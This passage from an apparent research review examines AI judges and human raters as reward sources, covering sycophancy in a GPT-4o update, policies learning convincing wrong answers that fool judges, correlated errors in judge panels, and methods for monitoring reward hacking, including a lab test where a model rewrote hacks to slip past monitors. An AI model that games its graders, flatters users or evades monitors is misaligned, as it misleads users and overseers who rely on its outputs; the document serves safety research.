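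The trial compares finished policies, so it gives little evidence about how either method performs under longer training. Its human evaluators could also miss errors. The researchers noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a small blind test of 70 examples, people's scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly between the two policies.

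More recent work treats AI and human labels as complements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, acknowledges that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue, and examines how the AI labeller's bias affects what the policy learns. It cites Xia and colleagues (2026), who study how to combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and prove conditions under which the mixture recovers human preferences. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that mixing the two gave no gain over human labels alone, though they thought other approaches might do better.

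### Human raters also make systematic errors

Comparisons like these use human preference as the standard, but some human errors are systematic. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm chose the longer answer 62 percent of the time and the answer containing a list 69 percent of the time. The simulated annotators did so at nearly the same rates, 64 and 63 percent. Longer answers may often be better, but the crowdworkers also rated the 7-billion-parameter policy slightly above ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues think this was because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

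Human raters also tend to reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews studies showing that human preference labels favour answers that match the user's stated views, and that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which texts they call toxic.

They then propose another source of error, which is that a rater's judgements may shift under sustained stress. In their model, a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

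σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

where x is the prompt, r is the rater's score and σ is the same function as in the preference model's loss. The preference model learns the average of this probability over all the states in the data. If the states vary independently around a stable centre, the effect resembles noise. If tiring or distressing work keeps many raters in the same state for weeks, their labels lean the same way and averaging won't correct them.

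This is still a hypothesis, because the paper proposes tests and an audit but does not measure any such drift. Most public evidence of annotator strain also comes from content moderation, and much less comes from ranking chatbot answers.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes human errors worse. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers to check the answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 programming students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. The percentage of wrong answers that people accepted rose after RLHF in all three experiments.

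| Task | Training reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Preference model for this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions about stories | General preference model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the stories, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In programming, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a checker wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

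*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, disputes what this experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. It reports that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference model saw none of the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and because the preference model couldn't reward correct answers either, persuasion was the main way left to raise the score.

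Researchers reran the general preference model's experiment with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result may also depend on the older model. They did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments. They also found that roughly a third of the programming problems were cut short.

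The rise in false positives is therefore weak evidence that normal RLHF misleads people. It is still a useful warning about rewards given without checking the facts, because a reference-free AI judge grading an obscure medical question is in much the same position as that preference model. The rise on the story questions is about as large as the one Zhou measured when Qwen3-4B judged its own answers.

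### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the post does not say whether the primary signal came from people, AI judges or both.

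A thumbs-up often means the user liked the reply, and users sometimes prefer agreement to good advice. Many users share that bias, so more ratings would not average it out.

The checks before release had the same weakness. The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

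People noticed the fault quickly once the model was in wide use. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback had helped cause the fault and was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it found the problem.

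### Would maximizing human ratings be fatal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more pessimistic account of human error in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He describes human raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A preference model that predicts human ratings well must therefore predict the mistakes too, and it will give a high score to an answer that would trick people into rating it highly. Making the model more accurate does not help, because a perfect one would reproduce every human error. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently powerful system that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

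Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits even when their training data has twenty wrong labels for every right one, as long as the right label is more common than any single wrong one. Biased ratings might therefore reduce performance only slightly if they meet the same condition. But a systematic error can violate that condition by leading most raters to choose the same wrong answer.

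Another reply is that nobody maximizes the reward perfectly. In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarize text from human feedback and varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. As they weakened the penalty, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Developers who stop near the peak get a better model despite the raters' errors. This answers Yudkowsky for today's systems, but only if developers know where the peak is. It is less reassuring about a system capable enough to look for the raters' mistakes by itself, since a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people go wrong.

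If the argument is right, it also applies to AI judges. An AI judge's mistakes can be at least as regular as a person's, as with the judges that accepted a single bracket as a correct solution. A judge that learned from human text and human ratings may share many human errors and add some of its own.

### What changes when the rater is a model

The clearest difference is that AI labels cost less. In AlpacaFarm, a thousand pairs cost about $300 to label with humans, $12 with the simulated pool, and $6 when a coin flip decided half the labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels are more than ten times cheaper than human ones. The lower cost has a safety benefit, because a developer can afford to label the current policy's answers repeatedly and keep the preference model up to date.

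A consistent AI judge gives a preference model cleaner data, which helped in AlpacaFarm, but it also repeats its mistakes reliably enough for a policy to exploit them. Human inconsistency offers less protection against this than it seems to, because the policy trains against a preference model fitted to people's choices. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62 percent of the time, the preference model gives the longer answer a fixed bonus of about half a point, as reliably as an AI judge with the same bias would.

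Human raters probably bring more variety than a single AI judge. In AlpacaFarm, differences between the underlying models caused the most disagreement among the 13 simulated annotators, so giving one model several prompts added less variety. Human raters naturally differ in experience and opinion, though perhaps less than their numbers suggest. According to research that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize, language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of people who are Western, white, college-educated and young.

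An AI judge's errors can be much faster to correct than human raters' errors, provided that someone finds them. Dubois and colleagues planned two weeks for their crowdworkers to label about 20,000 pairs of answers. The judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run graded nearly eight answers a second, and at that speed regrading those 40,000 answers would take about an hour and a half. A developer can rewrite the judge's instructions and start again the same day, but new instructions don't always work. Liu, Yu and colleagues revised theirs several times, but GPT-OSS-120B still rewarded refusals that cited an invented policy. Instructions to people can also fail, but a person can ask what they mean or point out a case they don't cover.

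Human raters give developers more chances to notice that something is wrong, because they read the answers they label and can be compared with one another. Dubois and colleagues dropped one crowdworker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, far less often than the others' did. With a single AI judge, there are no other raters whose disagreement might reveal a problem. Still, in ordinary RLHF, human raters see the habits a policy develops during training only if the developer collects new labels or asks them to test the trained model.

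Having people review an AI judge's verdicts would restore some of that chance, but people review a machine's work less critically than one might hope. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the corrections, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch.

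## Does a panel of judges remove the single point of failure?

Using several AI judges instead of one may restore some of the variety that human raters bring. The hope is that the judges make mistakes on different answers. If three judges each accept 10 percent of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three accept a wrong answer 0.1 percent of the time, and a majority accepts it 2.8 percent of the time. An answer that exploits one judge would then receive little reward, because the other two would usually reject it.

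### Programs that failed together

Engineers have hoped to remove single points of failure from software in the same way. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. The usual reliability estimates for such systems assumed that the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

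Six of the versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. If versions with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual versions did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that are easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities.

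Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they tested, and said voting might still improve reliability, though by less than independence predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the pair replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

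Researchers have measured the same effect in AI judges. They record which test items each judge gets wrong, correlate the errors of every pair of judges, and put the average correlation into the formula for the effective number of judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A judge's answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges.

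*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used a task closer to RLAIF, in which the judge picks the better of two answers and is counted wrong if it disagrees with the benchmark's reference choice. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but they shared more of their errors and so were equivalent to only 1.41.

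In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had seven models, each with three prompts, check whether a product description supports a claim such as "the colour is silver". These 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel also helped determine the reference labels. Each product came with a label from the program that generated it, and when the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did 89 percent of the time, the researchers accepted it without human review. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 3 percent.

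| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Correlation within a family and across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.44 within, 0.39 across |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.51 | 0.08 lower within; 0.19 higher on a second dataset |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models from 3 developers | 0.56 | 1.41 | No pairs within a family |
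| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models, 3 prompts each | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.53 within, 0.34 across |

The family effect is clear only in the Amazon study, where two judges from the same family are the same model with different prompts. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using judges from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. Mixing strong and weak models did more to make errors independent in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. The correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

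A higher effective number doesn't always mean better verdicts, though. That mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three frontier judges, with an effective number of 1.41, reached 93.3 percent, probably because the weaker judges in the mixed panel cast more wrong votes. Hossain and colleagues also simulated a flaw that only some judges have by reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had backed the other answer. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's verdicts became less reliable.

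Mistakes in the reference labels can make judges look more alike than they are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that random noise in the reference adds the same amount to every judge's measured error, which looks like a mistake they all share. Kohli deliberately included items that people disagree about, but even on the items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of their reference labels, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Label noise probably explains only a small part of the overlap.

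### Training against a panel

Correlations on a fixed test set don't show what happens once a policy trains against the panel. Researchers first studied this with preference models. Two papers from late 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste, Anwar and colleagues and *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, tested groups of preference models as the reward. A developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. If five models score an answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, the average is 7 and the lowest is 3, so under the lowest-score rule an answer gets a high reward only if every model scores it highly.

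According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, the groups often reduced overoptimization and worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning on preferences. But all the members shared some failures, which policies could still exploit.

Afrin and Shihab then tested five reward models by using them to choose the best of 32 answers to grade-school maths questions. Choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model typically did, and the average overestimated the chosen answer's quality by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The small model that wrote the answers got only 3 percent of them right, so no method had much room to stand out.

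Results under training have been worse with AI judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy learned grade-school maths from a judge's probability of answering "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the policy judged itself, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent, then collapsed during longer training while the reward kept rising. The researchers then averaged the scores of four judges, the policy and frozen models from three other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found stock phrases that most of the judges endorsed. Showing the judge the true answer on 1 percent of training prompts largely prevented the collapse.

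Zhou tried a stricter rule, under which a panel accepted an answer only if its Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did. After a policy had trained on the panel's verdicts, the panel accepted 55 percent of the policy's wrong answers in the first of three runs, barely fewer than the 57 percent that Llama, the strictest judge, accepted alone. The panel's average over the three runs was 65 percent. Training had created much of this agreement among the judges. All three newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and in 117 of these cases none of them had accepted the policy's earlier wrong answer to the same question.

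When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 percent. When the reward came only from the policy's own verdicts, the Qwen judge accepted 77 percent of wrong answers after training, although Zhou measured this on a larger set of questions. Learning to satisfy three judges may have taught the policy errors that convince judges in general.

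The judges on a panel can also reject the same correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The AI judges had low confidence in correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. When the researchers made single judges strict enough to teach caution, the trained models answered "I don't know" for 53 to 98 percent of the former-state capitals they had previously answered correctly, on questions that never appeared in training.

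A majority vote of five judges didn't help. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers of this kind, and the two models trained on its grades then refused 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known. Models trained with an answer key refused at most 2 percent. The loss didn't show up in accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know."

### Can any voting rule escape a shared blind spot?

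Zhou argues that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem. A rule is *monotone* if an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting, unanimity and averaging are all monotone.

The argument assumes that every judge responds to the same thing, namely how plausible a wrong answer looks. Call this s. Judge i accepts with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and for a given s the judges decide independently. Under any monotone rule that accepts a unanimous yes, the panel's acceptance probability h(s) never falls as s rises either, and it is at least the chance that all N judges accept:

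h(s) ≥ q₁(s) · q₂(s) · … · q_N(s)

If every judge is almost certain to accept the most plausible wrong answers, the panel is too. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, so they become the kind the panel is least likely to reject.

Suppose each of three judges accepts 80 percent of plausible wrong answers and 20 percent of implausible ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each judge accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5 percent of them. If their errors are correlated only through plausibility, the figure is (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2, or 26 percent. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 51 percent.

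The conclusion is strongest when the acceptance probabilities approach 1. If ten judges each independently accept 80 percent of plausible wrong answers, a unanimous panel would pass only 11 percent of them. In Zhou's first run, Llama still rejected 43 percent of the wrong answers after training, so its acceptance probability was far below 1. However, requiring unanimity also rejects more right answers. If ten judges each independently accept 95 percent of right answers, the panel passes only 60 percent.

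Zhou's evidence for a single shared signal is mixed. The three judges' verdicts on wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, but all three accepted 581 wrong answers, only 17 percent more than the roughly 497 expected if their verdicts were independent. Most of the panel's failure came from Qwen and Gemma, which each accepted over 90 percent of wrong answers and so rarely vetoed one. The overlap mattered more in programming, where three judges all accepted 16 percent of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent judges.

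The assumption about plausibility fails for a judge that commits to its own solution before comparing it with the policy's answer. In Zhou's tests, such a judge accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers. If every member of a panel must accept an answer for it to pass, the panel can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member, so one such judge protects the panel from wrong answers on questions that judge can solve. Zhou's argument therefore applies only to panels whose members all grade by how an answer looks.

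Afrin and Shihab prove a related limit that doesn't depend on plausibility or on the voting rule. Suppose two judges score an answer 8 and 6. The answer may deserve a 7, with one judge a point too generous and the other a point too harsh. Or it may deserve a 4, with the judges 4 and 2 points too generous. No calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so measuring the error they share requires outside evidence about quality.

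### Where panels do help

Panels usually beat their average member. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5 percent accuracy, and their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time. The best single judge nearly matched the majority on that dataset, and on two others it beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But a developer needs trusted labels to identify the best judge, which can change from task to task. In the Amazon study the panel reached 95.2 percent and the best single configuration reached 92.1, though the way the researchers made the reference labels favours the panel.

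Averaging also reduces the errors that judges don't share, which gives the policy a steadier reward. Some exploits earn less from a panel too. A trick that fools one judge in five earns a fifth of the reward under averaging and none if the judges must be unanimous. Even half the reward may be too little for a policy to learn an exploit, since the policy that Egashira and colleagues trained didn't exploit a trigger word that passed only half the time. Empty replies fooled some judges, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all of them on one question set, so a unanimous panel that included it would have too.

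Using judges from different developers also gives some protection against tampering, even if their ordinary errors overlap. Someone who plants a flaw in one judge can't get a bad answer past a panel that must be unanimous without compromising the other judges. They could still make that judge block good answers, though a majority rule would limit the damage.

Extra judges multiply the cost of grading. Scarinci and colleagues paid $290.50 to run 21 configurations on 12,726 products, or about 2.3 cents per product. At that price, grading the million answers in a modest training run would cost about $23,000.

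A panel of any size still has single points of failure, because the judges usually read the same rubric and one program combines their scores. If the rubric mostly rewards including more facts, as in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, judges that apply it correctly would all reward the same long, less accurate answers.

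## How can a failing judge be noticed when no human reads the outputs?

Even a panel of judges can go wrong, so a developer needs a way to tell during a run when a higher reward no longer means better answers. The training reward is almost useless for this because it rises whether the answers have improved or the judge has started overrating them.

In all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's reward peaked at or within 25 steps of the last checkpoint. With the strong judge, the panel's reward also peaked near the end, so the training reward was a fair guide. With the weak judge, the panel's reward peaked around the middle of the run, and the training reward did not show this. Testing on new prompts would not have helped, because the researchers measured these rewards on 300 prompts that the policy had not trained on, and the judge made the same mistakes on them.

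### A stronger judge at intervals

One way to notice a failing judge is to have a better "gold" judge grade a small sample of answers during training, as Yang and colleagues did every 20 steps. They also recorded the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected. The warning sign is a gold score that falls while the training judge's score rises, since a steady gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

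The second judge can add fairly little to the cost of judging. If a developer graded 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints, about the schedule Mahmoud and colleagues used, the second judge would grade 5,700 answers, compared with about a million for the training judge. If it cost 20 times as much per answer, it would add about 11 percent to the cost of judging. A panel of three such judges would add about 34 percent.

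The warning can come late, however. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the gold score late in training averaged only three points below its peak. A fall that small is hard to tell from ordinary variation at first, so a developer would probably recognize the peak only after passing it and would need a saved checkpoint to return to it. This method also misses any answer that fools both judges, such as the refusals GPT-OSS-120B rewarded, which cited an invented policy.

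### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no second judge. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from the answers it would write if it were given the rubric.

During training, the policy sees only the prompt. To measure the gap, the researchers add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer o with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

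Δ = average of [ℓ_prompt(o) − ℓ_rubric(o)]

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, it contributes −0.4 to the gap, so a typical token was about 1.5 times as likely with the rubric. The gap Δ is negative on average, and −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it. A gap close to zero means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric.

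The measure makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric are good, which the researchers checked in the two weak-judge runs. In medicine, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, at least 0.45 above the policy's highest score without the rubric. Learning to meet the criteria should therefore make the policy's ordinary answers more like those written with the rubric, while learning phrases that only a weak judge credits should not.

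In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judges, the gap peaked mid-run and then levelled off or reversed. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The result also held for larger policies. The two peaks coincided for the 14-billion-parameter policy and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion one.

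Measuring the gap takes 3,000 answers at each of 19 checkpoints, about 57,000 in all, or roughly 6 percent of the answers in the training run. The benefit was small in the weak-judge medical runs, where stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward and stopping when the training reward peaked lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. A stopping signal would matter more in a run like Yang and colleagues' science run, where the gold score fell by more than 20 points.

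The measure also can't detect a problem with the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric. The measure doesn't apply to a judge that gives a single score without written criteria.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can also mix questions with known answers into the test prompts without showing the judge the answers. A short program can then check the model's responses against the known answers to measure the acceptance gap, which requires nothing extra except the judge's verdicts.

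A few hundred questions are enough to catch a large failure. With 200 questions, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 23-point growth in the acceptance gap in Zhou's main experiment would have stood out, but a change of three or four points would not. The questions must stay out of training, or the policy may learn their answers.

The larger weakness is that these questions cover only tasks with known answers. A policy could learn to flatter people who ask for advice and still do arithmetic honestly. Averages can hide failures even on factual questions. Only a test that asked about former states would have revealed what Yue and Vance's models had lost.

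### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge for their CHERRL experiments and built an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. For each answer, the agent receives the training step, the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the total score, but not the clean score, the bonus for the planted feature or any description of that feature.

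The agent can read answers from any step, run statistics and write its own analysis programs. It usually compares early and late answers, guesses at a habit that may have spread, and measures how common that habit is at steps in between. It then narrows down when the habit began to spread and reports a starting step with its evidence. If the evidence supports none of its guesses, it can finish without raising an alarm.

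Wang and colleagues tested the agent on the six runs in which the policy had exploited the planted bias. Both versions, built on different Qwen models, flagged all six. The better version placed the start of the exploitation within 16 steps of the reference step in five runs. In the sixth, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range the researchers considered plausible, because the habit had spread so gradually. An audit cost about five cents in model fees on average.

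Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also flagged all six runs but was less accurate about when exploitation began. Simpler monitors read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 steps. They assessed each step separately and missed three of the six runs. A single answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more looks ordinary, and the habit becomes suspicious only when it spreads during training.

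The agent was less reliable at identifying what had gone wrong. In the run that rewarded that closing phrase, one version of the agent labeled the problem as longer answers and the other as self-praise, although both cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on either label could have fixed the wrong thing.

The test also didn't measure a false-alarm rate, because it left out the two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias. An alarm that went off on every run would also have scored six out of six. All the planted biases left visible traces in the wording or layout, but a policy that had learned to make convincing factual mistakes might leave none.

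### How many answers would a person have to read?

People can recognize habits like these when they know what to look for. Five of the CHERRL researchers labelled 120 answers for the planted habit without knowing which stage of training each came from, and pairs of them agreed on 85 percent of the labels on average. In a real run, a reader would first have to find the habit.

If a pattern appears in a share p of answers, the number that someone must read at random for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

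n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small. For a pattern in 1 percent of answers, n is 299. A run of a million answers would contain about 10,000 examples of the pattern, and the reader would have looked at 0.03 percent of the run. In the strong-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the final answers averaged 5,778 characters, or roughly four minutes of reading each, so 299 of them would take about 20 hours.

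A pattern that shows up only once may go unnoticed, because one odd answer in 300 looks like an accident. If the pattern appears in 1 percent of answers, reading about 630 of them gives a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least three times.

Convincing mistakes are even harder to catch, because the reader has to recognize them as mistakes. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers caught only 35 percent of the trained model's wrong answers about long stories and accepted the rest. The table shows what that would mean for spot checks.

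| Share of answers with the pattern | Answers to read if the reader recognizes every case | Answers to read if the reader recognizes 35 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 7 | 23 |
| 10 percent | 29 | 85 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 855 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 8,558 |

The last column assumes that each mistake has the same chance of being caught. If the policy has learned a kind of mistake that readers always accept, reading more outputs will not help. Someone skimming the solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 would miss the mistake unless they redid the sum.

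Spreading the reading over the run works better than doing it all at once. In the earlier example, the share of answers using the trick rose from under 2 percent to 35 percent in eight updates. Reading ten answers from a checkpoint where the share is 35 percent gives about a 99 percent chance of seeing the trick. Doing this at 19 checkpoints means reading 190 answers, which takes about 13 hours.

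### What laboratories report

Laboratories mostly use AI models to review their training runs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes checks before and during training. Before training, Anthropic looks for tasks where a model could earn reward by cheating. This search found many problems but missed some flawed tasks. During training, automated monitors review the model's attempts.

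Anthropic tested the monitors on a varied set of realistic reward hacks. The monitors detected about 90 percent of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have treated those hacks as severe issues. One hack they did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it, the same failure that Zhou measured.

Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of detected hacks to make them harder to spot. After a single rewrite, the monitors still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent of the hacks fell below that threshold. The company considers this second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train directly on the monitors' verdicts. Training on them would let the policy learn to exploit the monitors too.

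Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task during a whole training run. Claude Opus 4.8 checked attempts sampled at every training step for this behavior and judged whether they had earned a reward. On a large group of coding tasks, this happened in about 0.06 percent of attempts, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. At 0.06 percent, a person reading at random would need about 5,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one case. The check would not count a fluent wrong answer that a judge accepts, because it looks for stolen answers.

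Anthropic and OpenAI also look for models that reason about how they will be graded. Anthropic found such reasoning in most of the long coding attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, even when the prompt had not mentioned a grader, but thinks most of these cases do not involve gaming the grader. OpenAI calls the behaviour "verbalized metagaming" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Searching for such reasoning can only catch a policy that writes it down, and training can reinforce a trick that the policy never reasons about.

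People still found one of the most serious problems in the Mythos 5.1 run by reading transcripts. Early in training, Anthropic staff noticed that some tasks involving a computer's graphical interface rewarded destructive actions. A few opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, which encouraged it to guess one. AI classifiers struggle with such tasks because it is often unclear what should count as cheating.

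Anthropic then audited all its tasks of this type and found that about half encouraged cheating or left an opening for it. It removed the flawed tasks from future runs until it could improve them. The tests before training had missed these openings partly because the company ran them with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the tricks the newer model found.

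## Can the trusted part of the training pipeline be made smaller?

The flawed tasks that Anthropic's staff found were part of the pipeline's trusted computing base, the set of parts whose failure is enough to spoil the reward. Monitoring can catch such failures after they happen, but a security engineer would also try to make the trusted parts fewer or simpler.

| Part | What its failure does | Can people inspect it? |
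|---|---|---|
| Principles or rubric | The judge rewards the wrong qualities even when it follows the text exactly | Yes, though omissions are hard to spot |
| Judge's weights | Some kind of bad answer earns high scores, and the policy learns to write it | Only by testing |
| Judge's prompt | A change of wording makes every verdict more lenient or more strict | The text yes, its effect only by testing |
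| Answer parser | The code misreads a verdict or invents one | Yes, it is a short program |
| Sandbox and test harness | The policy reads the answers or changes its own score | Yes, but there are many routes to close |
| Reference answers and labels | Training punishes right answers and rewards wrong ones | Yes, one at a time, often by an expert |
| Training code | The right scores reach the wrong answers, or reach them with the wrong sign | Yes, though it is much longer than the parser |

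People can read everything in the table except the weights, but readable parts still fail when nobody checks them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven failures from systems where one AI model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that scores best.

In one system, an optimizer was trying to improve the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the parser filled in a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

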